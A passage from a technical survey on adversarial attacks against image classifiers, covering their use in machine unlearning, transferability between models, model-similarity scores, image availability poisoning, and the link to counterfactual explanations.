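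| Model | Retained classes | Forgotten class |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.80% | 63.97% |
| Retrained | 86.57% | 0.00% |
| ZS-PAG with PGD | 85.47% | 1.40% |
| ZS-PAG with FGSM | 85.43% | 2.00% |
| ZS-PAG with Carlini-Wagner | 84.46% | 0.90% |
| ZS-PAG with DeepFool | 85.49% | 0.72% |

Accuracy on the retained classes varied by about one percentage point between attacks, which is no more than the variation between runs. Accuracy on the forgotten class also differed only slightly between attacks, but by more than the variation between runs. It was closest to zero with the two minimum-norm attacks, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool. One class and three runs are too few to show whether this is a general advantage.

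The researchers also varied the perturbation budget, which changed the attack's success rate from 52% to 99%. Accuracy on the retained classes stayed at about 85%. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, so even a 52% success rate gives about 2,600 examples, while 100 for each of the nine other classes would take only 900. (The examples may be unevenly spread, because the second-highest score often belongs to a similar class.)

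Other methods use adversarial examples in a similar way. *Learning to Unlearn* adds them to the fine-tuning data to preserve the rest of the decision boundary. *Retain-Free Machine Unlearning for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) runs targeted PGD from each forgotten recording towards several randomly chosen labels, and starts each run with a different small perturbation to vary the examples. Variety may matter more than short perturbations when the examples have to represent all the missing data.

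### Why is AMUN more sensitive than ZS-PAG?

AMUN relies on each adversarial example to lower the model's confidence in one particular image. If the example is too far from that image, the model may not forget it, and good examples for other images won't fix this. ZS-PAG pools its examples to estimate a subspace, so it can discard failed attacks, and differences between individual perturbations tend to average out.

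The choice of subspace still matters. On SVHN, fine-tuning with random labels lowered accuracy on the retained classes from 95.5% to 80.4%. Protecting a random subspace lowered it further, to 59.1%, while protecting the subspace estimated from adversarial examples kept it at 95.0%. ZS-PAG therefore depends on adversarial examples, but all four attacks seem to have produced good enough ones.

Part of the contrast may come from what the researchers measured. Chen, Zhu and colleagues compared the four attacks only on accuracy, whereas much of the harm from AMUN's weaker attack showed up in the membership test. ZS-PAG could have a similar weakness that accuracy doesn't reveal.

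### Would a decision-based attack work?

No published unlearning experiment seems to use a decision-based attack. All the attacks compared here use gradients, which developers can normally compute if they can change a model's weights. The following predictions are therefore inferences from the results above.

For AMUN, a decision-based attack should work about as well as PGD if it finds equally short perturbations, so the results would depend heavily on the query budget. In the CIFAR-10 tests described earlier, the Boundary Attack's perturbations were still much longer than HopSkipJump's after 5,000 queries, so stopping the Boundary Attack at that point would probably leave much of the data unforgotten.

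With enough queries, HopSkipJump might do better than AMUN's version of PGD, which can overshoot the boundary because it doubles its budget each time. But 20,000 queries for each of 5,000 images would take 100 million forward passes, while PGD needs at most 250,000 gradient steps for each budget it tries.

ZS-PAG should tolerate larger perturbations, but without the retained data, the developer no longer has images of the target class from which to start a targeted decision-based attack. An untargeted attack can start from random noise, but if it stops early, its examples may still contain enough noise to activate different features from real images. The protected subspace would then match the retained classes poorly, even if every attack changed the label.

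## Do examples from different attacks carry over to other models?

An adversarial example transfers if it also changes the label predicted by a model that the attack never used. Ordinary PGD examples often transfer, but a modified PGD with the same budget produces examples that almost never do. A researcher who ran only one of these attacks could reach the wrong conclusion about why adversarial examples exist. There is much less reliable evidence about decision-based attacks, which stop at the decision boundary.

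### Do perturbations contain real features?

Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples exist because models learn patterns that predict the label but are easy to disturb. They call these patterns non-robust features.

With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature φ is a function that turns an input into a number. It is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y · φ(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

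where E is the average over the data. It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree with the label after the worst permitted perturbation:

E[min y · φ(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

where the minimum is over all permitted δ. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful, so an attacker can make it point to the wrong class with a change that people don't notice.

This would explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. Models trained on similar data would learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features for one model would often reverse them for another.

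Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by training a model on adversarial examples with "wrong" labels:

1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50.
2. Use targeted PGD to push each training image towards another class. For CIFAR-10, they used 100 steps and an L2 budget of 0.5.
3. Label each altered image with its target class.
4. Train a new model on these images alone, then test it on normal images with correct labels.

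Every image in the new training set looks mislabelled to a person. If the perturbations were meaningless noise, the new model should do no better than guessing, which gives about 10% accuracy. The table shows the new model's accuracies, including on Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs in nine broad classes.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
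| PGD examples, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| PGD examples, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With fixed targets, all images of a class have the same target, so every cat might be labelled "deer". A model that relied on the visible shape of a cat would call normal cats deer. The new model still labelled 43.7% of normal images correctly, so it must have learned something about deer from the perturbations.

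Random targets are a weaker test because a perturbation can also add faint traces of robust features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this with a linear classifier that could use only robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images after training on the random-target set, but only 6.8% after training on the fixed-target set. Robust features may therefore account for part of the 63.3%, but they don't explain the 43.7%. (Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, which seems to be the Restricted ImageNet result.)

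Wallace (2019) raised a different objection in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*. Wallace trained a network briefly, to about 63% accuracy, used it to label the CIFAR-10 training images, and kept only the 18,768 images it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on normal test images. A network can therefore learn from wrong labels without perturbations, because the labels contain information about the model that produced them.

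Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that such a model's mistakes also reflect real features. For example, a model that associates green backgrounds with frogs might call a horse on grass a frog, and a new model could learn the same association from that mistake. They also point to an experiment by Preetum Nakkiran in which the labels again matched a trained model's predictions, but the new model learned almost nothing useful about normal images.

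### An attack designed not to transfer

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, changed what PGD minimises. Ordinary targeted PGD lowers the attacked model's loss for the target class t. Nakkiran's version also tries to keep ten other models correct. At each step it lowers

L(f, x′, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

where x′ is the altered image, y is its correct label, f is the attacked model, and f₁ to f₁₀ are networks with the same architecture but different random starts. The added term penalises any perturbation that would also mislead the other networks.

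Suppose we attack the earlier two-input classifier, f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, and test the resulting examples on a separately trained model. The second model uses only the first input and labels a point "positive" when g(x) = 5x₁ − 6 is above zero. Both models label (2, 1) positive. PGD with ε = 1 moves it to (1, 0), where f is −2 and g is −1, so the example transfers. Lowering only the second input by 1.3 gives (2, −0.3), where f is −0.2 but g is still 4, so only the first model's label changes and the example doesn't transfer.

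Nakkiran tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 networks, then repeated the fixed-target training experiment. The "transfer" column gives the share of examples that a newly trained network also assigned to the target class. The last two columns give results for a network trained on the adversarial examples and tested on normal images.

| Norm and attack | Success on attacked model | Transfer | Correct label | Next class's label |
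|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| L-infinity, modified PGD | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| L2, PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| L2, modified PGD | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Each training image's target was the next class in the list, so a network that learned from the visible objects would label normal images as the next class. After training on the modified attack's examples, the network did this more than 70% of the time, which showed that it had learned to ignore the perturbations.

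The two attacks used the same norms, budgets and number of steps, and both succeeded almost every time on the attacked model, so an ordinary robustness test would hardly distinguish them. But the PGD results alone would suggest that adversarial perturbations are features of the data, and the modified attack's results alone that they are quirks of one model, or what Nakkiran calls "bugs".

The experiments support different claims, which can both be true. Ilyas and colleagues needed only to find some adversarial examples that contain useful features, and PGD was enough for that. Nakkiran's attack is a counterexample to the claim that all adversarial examples contain such features, but Engstrom and colleagues say they never meant to claim that.

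Ilyas and colleagues also see Nakkiran's result as support for their account of transfer. In their original study, they trained five architectures on the fixed-target examples. The original ResNet-50's adversarial examples transferred more often to the architectures that learned more from that training set. Nakkiran's examples fit the same trend, since they rarely transferred and taught a new network almost nothing useful.

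Nakkiran suggests that PGD finds shared features, even though other solutions exist, because it follows the gradient, which mixes a component related to the target class with one that is more or less random. For example, if aeroplanes usually appear against blue skies, perturbing a photo of a dog towards "aeroplane" may make the image slightly bluer. This fits the finding by Menn and colleagues that perturbations averaged over many networks showed recognisable objects, since averaging would remove much of the random component.

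The norm and budget may matter too. With L-infinity PGD, the new network gave the next class's label more often than the correct one, while with L2 PGD it gave the correct label more often. But Nakkiran's L2 budget was 2.5, whereas an L-infinity perturbation of 8/255 has an L2 length of at most 1.74, so perturbation size alone could explain the difference.

Nakkiran also built a dataset in which a network's vulnerability had little to do with useful features. The images were entirely black or white, with some pixel noise, and 10% had the wrong label. A linear classifier could tolerate changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. But a ResNet-18 trained to 99.9% accuracy on 10,000 of these images changed its prediction on almost all test images after a perturbation of 0.01. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network, which suggests that the vulnerability came from memorising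 the wrong labels.

### How often does PGD exploit quirks of one model?

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how much each adversarial example relies on features that other models share. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and averaged their class scores. Let F(x) be this average. For an original image x and its adversarial version x′, their measure is

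D = JS(F(x), F(x′)) / R

Here JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two sets of class scores differ. R is the average distance between the scores for normal images of the two classes involved. If the attack made the model classify a cat as a dog, R would be the average distance between the scores for normal cats and normal dogs.

A D near 1 means the other networks' scores changed as much as they would between a normal cat and a normal dog. A D near 0 means their scores hardly changed, so the example probably exploits a quirk of the attacked network. For example, if the scores changed by 0.04 and the scores for a normal cat and a normal dog differed by 0.80, D would be 0.05.

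Crawford and colleagues ran targeted PGD with 100 steps on CIFAR-10 and calculated D for the successful examples. The table shows the share of these examples with D below 0.10 for three ways of training the same architecture.

| L-infinity budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
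| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

On the ordinary network, most successful examples at 1/255 were specific to that network, but almost none were at 8/255. Nakkiran's L-infinity attack did produce examples specific to one model at 8/255, so they exist, but ordinary PGD rarely finds them.

The pattern was similar on SVHN, where the share fell from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255. But the budget at which shared features become the main ones PGD uses depends on the model. At 8/255, PGD used shared features almost entirely when attacking the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, while more than a third of its successful examples on the adversarially trained network had a D below 0.10.

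Sharpness-aware training favours weights that keep the loss low even when they change slightly. It greatly reduced the share of model-specific examples at small budgets. To see whether it also made the shared features more robust, Crawford and colleagues ran a minimum-norm attack with gradients from the other networks. The average L2 perturbation needed to change the attacked network's label was 0.38 with both ordinary and sharpness-aware training, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. Sharpness-aware training therefore seems to remove many model-specific quirks without making the shared features harder to manipulate.

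### What happens after an ordinary change to the image?

Crawford and colleagues also compared ordinary PGD with Nakkiran's modified attack by applying random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to the finished examples. They had used the same changes in training, and a model trained on such changes should learn features that survive them.

| Examples, with an L-infinity budget of 16/255 | Kept the target label | Returned to the original label |
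|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 95.1% | 4.5% |
| Modified PGD | 3.9% | 85.7% |

Before these changes, the attacked network gave almost all the examples their target labels, so checking only the unaltered examples would miss most of the difference between the attacks. Altering the images is also a rough test of whether examples are specific to one model, and it doesn't require training other networks. The result depends on how strongly the images are altered and whether the model was trained on similar changes.

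Crawford and colleagues also repeated the test of what a new model can learn. With random targets, training on PGD examples gave 62.0% accuracy on normal images, compared with 11.3% for the modified attack. With fixed targets, the accuracies were 33.4% and 7.8%.

These results support D as a measure of transferable features, but a low value can have more than one cause. A perturbation might push every network towards the target class but be too small to change the other networks' class scores much, especially if those networks start out very confident.

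One way to check would be to lengthen the low-scoring perturbations without changing their direction. If the longer versions transferred, the originals would have failed because they were too small. Crawford and colleagues compared different budgets, but PGD can choose a new direction at each budget, so their comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of direction.

They counted only successful attacks, so the sample of images also changes with the budget. At 1/255, the ordinary network still labelled 66.5% of the test images correctly, so the successful examples probably came mostly from images close to the decision boundary. At 8/255, the attack succeeded on nearly all the images. Some of the change in D could therefore come from the different images rather than from how the attack behaves.

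### What does this mean for decision-based attacks?

Decision-based attacks usually stop at the attacked model's boundary, so their examples could transfer poorly. In the two-model example, DeepFool stops at (1.388, 0.184). This point changes the first model's label, but g is still 0.94 there, so the second model keeps the original label. DeepFool uses gradients, but a decision-based attack that reached the same point would also fail to transfer.

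In this example, HopSkipJump's earlier, longer perturbations transfer better. After one round, the attack reaches (1.15, 0.39), where g is −0.25, so the second model also changes its label. With more queries, the attack shortens the perturbation and approaches (1.4, 0.2), the nearest point on the first model's boundary, where g is 1 and the second model keeps its original label.

Real attacks can produce equally short perturbations. HopSkipJump's median L2 perturbation on CIFAR-10 was 0.13 after 20,000 queries. A PGD perturbation of 1/255 in every colour value has an L2 length of 0.22. Crawford and colleagues found that most successful examples at that budget were specific to one model. The comparison is rough because the networks, norms and targets differed, but it suggests that many well-optimised HopSkipJump examples would transfer poorly.

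If so, repeating the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues with HopSkipJump would probably give lower accuracy on normal images than PGD did. The attacked model could still be using non-robust features, because the perturbations might point in useful directions but be too small for a new model to learn from.

Attack directions found at the decision boundary may carry over to other models. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2023) found that gradients from different models are more similar at the boundary than at the original image. Its transfer attack, which uses gradients from several boundary points, improved the average success rate over earlier transfer attacks by 5.6% against ordinary networks and 14.9% against defended ones.

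HopSkipJump estimates the gradient's direction at the boundary from labels, so it might benefit from this similarity. The direction it finds could then transfer better than its stopping point suggests. To test this, researchers could move HopSkipJump and PGD examples to the same distance from the original image in the same norm and compare how often each transfers.

Chen and colleagues describe another decision-based method, the Biased Boundary Attack, which chooses directions to try by combining low-frequency noise with a surrogate model's gradient. Like PARS-OPT, it may favour features that the surrogate and target models share, so its results wouldn't necessarily apply to HopSkipJump.

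If a HopSkipJump search stops while its image still contains visible noise, other models could mislabel the image just because of that noise. A high transfer rate at that stage would be weak evidence that the models share features.

Direct evidence is hard to interpret. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) compared 14 attack settings and reports average transfer success rates of 94% for the Boundary Attack and 46% for untargeted PGD. But it also reports that attacks succeeded only about 87% of the time on the models they were designed for. It would be very surprising for the Boundary Attack to work better on other models than on its own target.

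The transfer figures may actually be the share of images that kept their labels. If so, PGD would transfer better than the Boundary Attack, as expected from the argument about stopping points. But this is a guess, and the figures are too uncertain to support either ranking.

*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) studies transfer with a version of HopSkipJump that uses the model's actual gradient at the boundary instead of an estimate. This version still follows the boundary as HopSkipJump does, but avoids the errors of estimating the gradient from labels. Comparing it with ordinary HopSkipJump could show how much those errors affect transfer, but results from the white-box version alone don't show how a label-only attack performs.

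More transfer isn't always better, since a fingerprint should transfer to copies but not to independent models.

### Using transfer to compare models

Transfer can also serve as a measure of how similar two models are. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, attack each model and test the resulting examples on the other. They count only images that both models originally label correctly. If T is the average share of examples that change the other model's label, in percent, their similarity score is

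SAT(A, B) = ln(max(T, s))

where s is a small positive number that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. T averages the transfer rates from A to B and from B to A, so the order of the models doesn't matter. If 60% of A's examples transfer to B and 40% of B's transfer to A, T is 50 and the score is 3.91. The highest possible score is ln(100), or 4.61.

Hwang and colleagues used this score to compare 69 ImageNet architectures, all with accuracies between 79% and 83%. They attacked 5,000 images per model, using PGD with 50 steps and an L-infinity budget of 8/255. They also trained two of the architectures, a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, in different ways. The table gives average scores, with the approximate equivalent transfer rates in brackets.

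| What differs between the models | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Learning rate and similar settings | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training method | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

The average score across the 69 architectures was 2.73, or a transfer rate of about 15%. Architecture therefore affected transfer more than the training method did. The basic type of architecture, such as a convolutional network or a transformer, mattered most, and the design of the first layers also had an effect.

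Combining two models improves accuracy most when they make different mistakes. Across all 2,346 pairs, those with lower similarity scores tended to gain more accuracy when combined, although the correlation was modest (−0.32).

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the choice of attack matters little for the ranking, as long as the attack is strong enough. They compared several attacks on eight of the models. Scores from PGD and AutoAttack had a correlation of 0.98, and attacks designed to transfer well or to use low frequencies gave similar results. They also tried an attack that works only on transformers, taking examples from one transformer and testing them on the other 68 models. Those scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the PGD scores.

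That is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend specifically on PGD, but the comparison included no decision-based attack. The scores themselves can also differ even when the correlation is high. If one attack transferred exactly half as often as another for every pair, all its scores would be 0.69 lower, but the ranking would be the same.

A decision-based attack could produce examples so close to the decision boundary that almost none transfer. Most pairs would then have very low scores, and a ranking based on the few successful transfers would be unreliable. Moving all the examples to the same distance from the original images might help.

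Another reason to use PGD here is that it takes much less computation. Attacking 5,000 images on each of 69 models takes about 17 million gradient steps with PGD, while HopSkipJump with 10,000 queries per image would take 3.45 billion queries. Someone comparing models through services that return only labels would have to use far fewer images or attack a surrogate instead.

### Making images useless for training

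People who publish images may want to stop others from training models on them. They can add small perturbations, called availability poisons, that make models trained on the images less accurate. They usually don't know which architecture someone will train, so the perturbations have to affect many models.

*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) finds that adversarial examples computed against a fixed network poison training data better than earlier methods. Models trained on them often do worse than random guessing on normal images. As in the experiments above, the explanation is that the perturbations contain useful features, but for the wrong class.

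Nakkiran explains how this follows from the fixed-target experiment. If PGD pushes every bird image towards "cat" but the images keep their correct label, "bird", a model trained on them may learn to associate cat features with the label "bird". It would then classify a normal cat image as a bird.

Only the label on each group of images differs from the original experiment. If every label moves back by one class, the new model's predictions should too. Ilyas and colleagues reported 43.7% accuracy, so a poisoned CIFAR-10 model should give 43.7% of normal images the previous class's label. Accuracy can fall below chance because the poison can make a model consistently wrong.

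By the same reasoning, we can read Nakkiran's results as a comparison of poisons. The share of normal images that received the next class's label in the original table is then the accuracy a model would have if trained on the poisoned images with correct labels.

| Attack used to make the poison | Accuracy, L-infinity | Accuracy, L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 40.4% | 27.3% |
| Modified PGD | 75.9% | 70.8% |

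Ordinary PGD therefore makes a much stronger poison, even though both attacks change the original model's label almost every time. A publisher who compared only those success rates would miss the difference, and needs to train new models on the poisoned images and measure their accuracy.

Targeted attacks have an advantage here because the publisher can choose the same wrong class for every image of a given class. If every bird image contains cat features, those features consistently appear with the label "bird". Random targets would spread features of many classes among the bird images, so a new model would be less likely to link any one class's features with that label.

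An untargeted attack probably falls in between. It often moves an image towards a similar class, so many birds might move towards the same wrong label, but others would move elsewhere. It also only needs to reduce the evidence for "bird", so it may not add strong features of another class. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* uses a class-targeted attack to move images of the same class consistently towards one wrong label.

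Decision-based attacks seem poorly suited to this purpose. Their smallest perturbations may contain too few features of the wrong class to influence a new model, and targeted searches need many queries per image. A publisher has little reason to accept these disadvantages, because it can usually train or download a surrogate network and compute its gradients.

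## Does the attack change the explanation of a decision?

A counterfactual explanation tells someone the smallest change to their details that would have altered a model's decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed these explanations for people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone earning £30,000 and explains that it would have offered one if they had earned £45,000. Browne and Swift (2020) point out in *Semantics and explanation* that finding such a change is formally the same problem as finding an adversarial example.

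Two successful attacks can lead to different advice for the same applicant. The advice seems to depend more on the distance measure, the starting point and any limits on what counts as a realistic change than on access to gradients, although few experiments separate these factors.

### Almost the same formula

Let x be the applicant's details, x′ the altered details and t the decision the applicant wants. The explanation solves

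minimise d(x, x′) subject to C(x′) = t

where d is a measure of distance and C is the predicted label. If d is the L2 norm of the change, this is a targeted minimum-norm attack. Wachter and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty, much as Carlini-Wagner does:

minimise (f(x′) − s)² + λ · d(x, x′)

Here f is the model's score, s is the target score (0 at the decision boundary) and λ is the weight on distance. Their penalty also grows if the score goes past s, whereas Carlini-Wagner's stays at zero once the label has changed by the required margin.

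### What separates an explanation from an attack?

Wachter and colleagues think most research on adversarial examples uses the wrong distance for explaining decisions, because it favours tiny changes to many inputs and a useful explanation involves only a few. They suggest adding up the absolute changes, each divided by how much that feature typically varies between people. Browne and Swift reply that limiting an explanation to a few features isn't enough. Changing one clearly visible pixel can often alter an image's label, but telling someone about that pixel doesn't explain the label.

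Wachter and colleagues also argue that a counterfactual should describe a situation that could really occur. This is reasonable, because nobody can act on advice to be 25 years old with 30 years of work experience. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) applies the idea to images. It removes unnatural patterns from attacks by passing them through a diffusion model, a type of image generator. But Browne and Swift note that some adversarial images still fool a model after being printed and photographed, so they can occur in the real world.

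Browne and Swift distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples by whether the altered features mean anything to a person. An applicant understands "income" but not "the redness of pixel 412", even though both are mathematically numbers in a list. Freiesleben (2020) disagrees in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, because researchers have attacked models that use meaningful features and have also produced understandable counterfactuals for images of digits.

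Freiesleben argues that an adversarial example, unlike a counterfactual, must be misclassified, so a perfect classifier would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. For example, an applicant who gets a loan by inventing two pets on the form has found an adversarial example, because the pets shouldn't affect the decision.

This test is hard to apply to loan decisions because it requires a correct answer to compare with, and Browne and Swift observe that such decisions have no ground truth outside the algorithm. The dispute is also partly about how to define an adversarial example. Under the broader definition that Brendel and colleagues use, the new label doesn't have to be a mistake, so every counterfactual is an adversarial example.

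Freiesleben's second distinction, which matters more for the choice of attack, is that a counterfactual has to be the closest input with a different label, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough to the original. If a more distant alternative changes the applicant's gender as well as their income, the explanation would suggest that gender mattered, even if the income change was enough on its own. PGD is a poor choice for explanations because it tends to use its whole budget and change features that didn't need to change.

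### One applicant, two pieces of advice

Minimum-norm attacks can still disagree. Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has either a high income or low debts. Its model computes

S = max(i − 4.5, 4(1 − d))

where i is yearly income and d is debt, both in units of £10,000, and approves the loan if S is above zero. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and debts of £20,000 has i = 3 and d = 2. The income part is −1.5 and the debt part is −4, so S is −1.5 and the bank refuses.

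DeepFool follows the gradient of S, which depends only on income here because the income part is larger. It advises the applicant to earn £15,000 more. (Its usual extra 2% makes this £15,300.)

HopSkipJump starts from someone the bank would approve. If that person earns £30,000 and has no debts, the search back towards the applicant stops at debts of £10,000. The advice is to repay just over £10,000, a smaller change than DeepFool's. But if HopSkipJump starts from someone with debts of £20,000 and an income of £60,000, the advice is the same as DeepFool's.

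Both attacks use the L2 norm, and both pieces of advice would work. The advice differs because the boundary has two parts and each attack reaches only one of them. A gradient attack with several starting points could reach both.

The distance measure also affects which advice counts as best. If incomes typically vary by £15,000 and debts by £5,000, the weighting that Wachter and colleagues suggest gives the income change a length of 1 and the debt change a length of 2. DeepFool's advice, the income change, is then the closer counterfactual.

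### How similar are the methods on real data?

*Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) compares two counterfactual methods with three attacks. It pairs the penalty method of Wachter and colleagues, which the paper calls SCFE, with both Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, and it pairs C-CHVAE with natural adversarial examples (NAE). Both C-CHVAE and NAE use a generative model that turns short codes into realistic records. Both methods search around the original record's code until the decoded record gets a different label.

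For a linear score f(x) = w·x + b and the L2 norm, the first three methods have simple solutions:

- SCFE: δ = (s − f(x)) · w / (λ + ‖w‖₂²)
- DeepFool: δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²
- Carlini-Wagner: δ = c · w, until the perturbation reaches the boundary

SCFE, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner all move the input along w and differ only in how far they move it. If s is 0, SCFE's solution approaches DeepFool's as λ approaches 0, and a suitable c makes Carlini-Wagner's solution match as well.

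Pawelczyk and colleagues also prove upper bounds on the differences. For SCFE and DeepFool, the bound is

‖((s − f(x))/λ) · (I − wwᵀ/(λ + ‖w‖₂²)) + (f(x)/‖w‖₂²) · I‖ · ‖w‖

where I is the identity matrix. The bound for Carlini-Wagner has −c in place of f(x)/‖w‖₂².

These bounds can be very loose. In the earlier classifier, f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, DeepFool moves (2, 1) by a distance of 1. With λ = 1, SCFE moves it 0.96 in the same direction, so the results are 0.04 apart, but the bound is 24. The bound includes directions at right angles to w, in which neither method moves. It also grows without limit as λ approaches zero, even though the two solutions become identical.

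For C-CHVAE and NAE, the bound is L(r₁ + r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the distances the two methods moved from the original code and L limits how fast the decoded record can change as the code changes. The bound holds even if the two methods moved in opposite directions.

The researchers tested the methods on data about income (Adult), criminal defendants (COMPAS) and credit applications (German Credit). The measured distances never exceeded the bounds, but the bounds are so loose that this is weak evidence of similarity. The rank correlations are more informative. A correlation of 1 means two methods put the feature changes in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

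| Data and model | SCFE and Carlini-Wagner | SCFE and DeepFool | SCFE and NAE | C-CHVAE and NAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Adult, neural network | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| German Credit, logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.99 |
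| German Credit, neural network | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.99 |

The gradient methods largely agreed with one another. SCFE agreed less with NAE, which needs only labels from the classifier. But NAE also restricts its search to realistic records, so label-only access may not explain the lower correlations. C-CHVAE and NAE agreed closely, which is unsurprising because they shared a generative model.

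Logistic regression has a linear score, so the formulas predict a correlation of exactly 1 between SCFE and the other two gradient methods, but the measured values were 0.88 to 0.95. One possible reason is that SCFE used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each feature's gradient, so SCFE's direction can differ from that of the weight vector w if the optimiser stops early.

Pawelczyk and colleagues let every method change every feature, including age and race. A bank would have to rule out such changes, and doing so might increase or decrease the agreement between methods.

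### Searching with labels alone

Some models have no useful gradient. A random forest, for example, combines many decision trees, so its output stays constant and then jumps. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, explain such models with a label-only method called Growing Spheres:

1. Draw 10,000 random points in a small ball around the original input. If any has a different label, halve the radius and repeat until none does.
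2. Draw 10,000 points in each of a series of thin layers, moving outwards until a label changes. Keep the closest point with a different label.
3. Undo the smallest feature change, then the next smallest, and stop before the original label returns.

The test used a random forest that predicted from 58 features whether a news article would be popular. For 80% of articles, the explanation changed nine features or fewer, and none changed more than 17. To be classified as popular, one unpopular article needed 2,016 more shares for the least-shared article it linked to and a rise of 913 in a measure of its keywords' popularity.

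The third step, the clean-up, makes these explanations short and would work after any attack because it needs only labels. A gradient search can also favour short explanations by using the L1 norm. In the earlier classifier, the smallest L2 perturbation changes both inputs, while the smallest L1 perturbation lowers only the second, by 1.25. The length of an explanation therefore depends more on the norm and the clean-up step than on access to gradients.

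Random search is likely to be less stable, though. If the boundary is flat, the best of 10,000 random directions typically reaches it at about twice the shortest distance with 58 features, and at about seven times the shortest distance with the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Two independent searches would find perturbations about 77 degrees apart with 58 features and almost at right angles with 784, so the third step could leave two different lists of features. This is a prediction, because Laugel and colleagues don't report repeated runs, and it assumes a flat boundary, which random forests don't have.

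Growing Spheres can also use far more queries than HopSkipJump, which typically needs thousands. With the layer thickness of 0.001 that Laugel and colleagues chose, Growing Spheres takes about 100 layers, or a million queries, to reach a boundary 0.1 away.

The method doesn't check whether its results are realistic. On MNIST, it changed the pixels one would expect when turning an 8 into a 9 or the reverse, but the results weren't proper digits. Among other black-box methods, CERTIFAI uses a genetic algorithm and FACE looks for short paths that take the density of the data into account, according to *Causality-based Counterfactual Explanation for Classification Models* (2021). A path through common kinds of applicant should give more realistic advice than a random direction, whether or not the model's gradients are available.

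### Explanations that start at the boundary

An attribution method gives each input feature a score for its importance to a decision. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, propose two methods that use x′, the nearest point with a different label. The boundary-based saliency map is the gradient of the original class's logit at x′. Boundary-based integrated gradients (BIG) instead averages the gradient along the line from x′ to x and multiplies it by the change in each feature:

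BIG(x) = (x − x′) · ∫₀¹ ∇f(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

In the earlier classifier, the gradient is (3, 4) everywhere, so the saliency map is the same whichever attack finds x′. BIG does depend on the attack. It gives the two features scores of 1.8 and 3.2 from the nearest boundary point, (1.4, 0.2), but 3 and 2 from HopSkipJump's first boundary point, (1, 0.5). Stopping a decision-based attack early can therefore reverse the features' ranking, even for a linear model.

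Wang and colleagues approximate the nearest point on the decision boundary by running PGD, Auto-PGD and Carlini-Wagner and keeping the closest result. They compare BIG with adversarial gradient integration (AGI), which uses only PGD and adds up gradients along its path. On an ordinary ResNet-50, 54% of BIG's attribution fell inside the box around the object, compared with 48% of AGI's. The boundary-based saliency map scored 47%, the same as an ordinary gradient. These figures favour BIG, but a model may rely on the background, so attribution outside the box isn't necessarily wrong. BIG and AGI also follow different paths, so the choice of attack may not explain the difference in their scores.

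*MFABA* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to isolating the effect of the attack. Its method also adds up gradients along the path of an attack, and the paper tests one version whose steps use only the gradient's signs, like FGSM, and another whose steps keep the gradient's direction. The table shows insertion scores, which measure how quickly the model recognises the image as pixels are restored in order of importance (higher is better).

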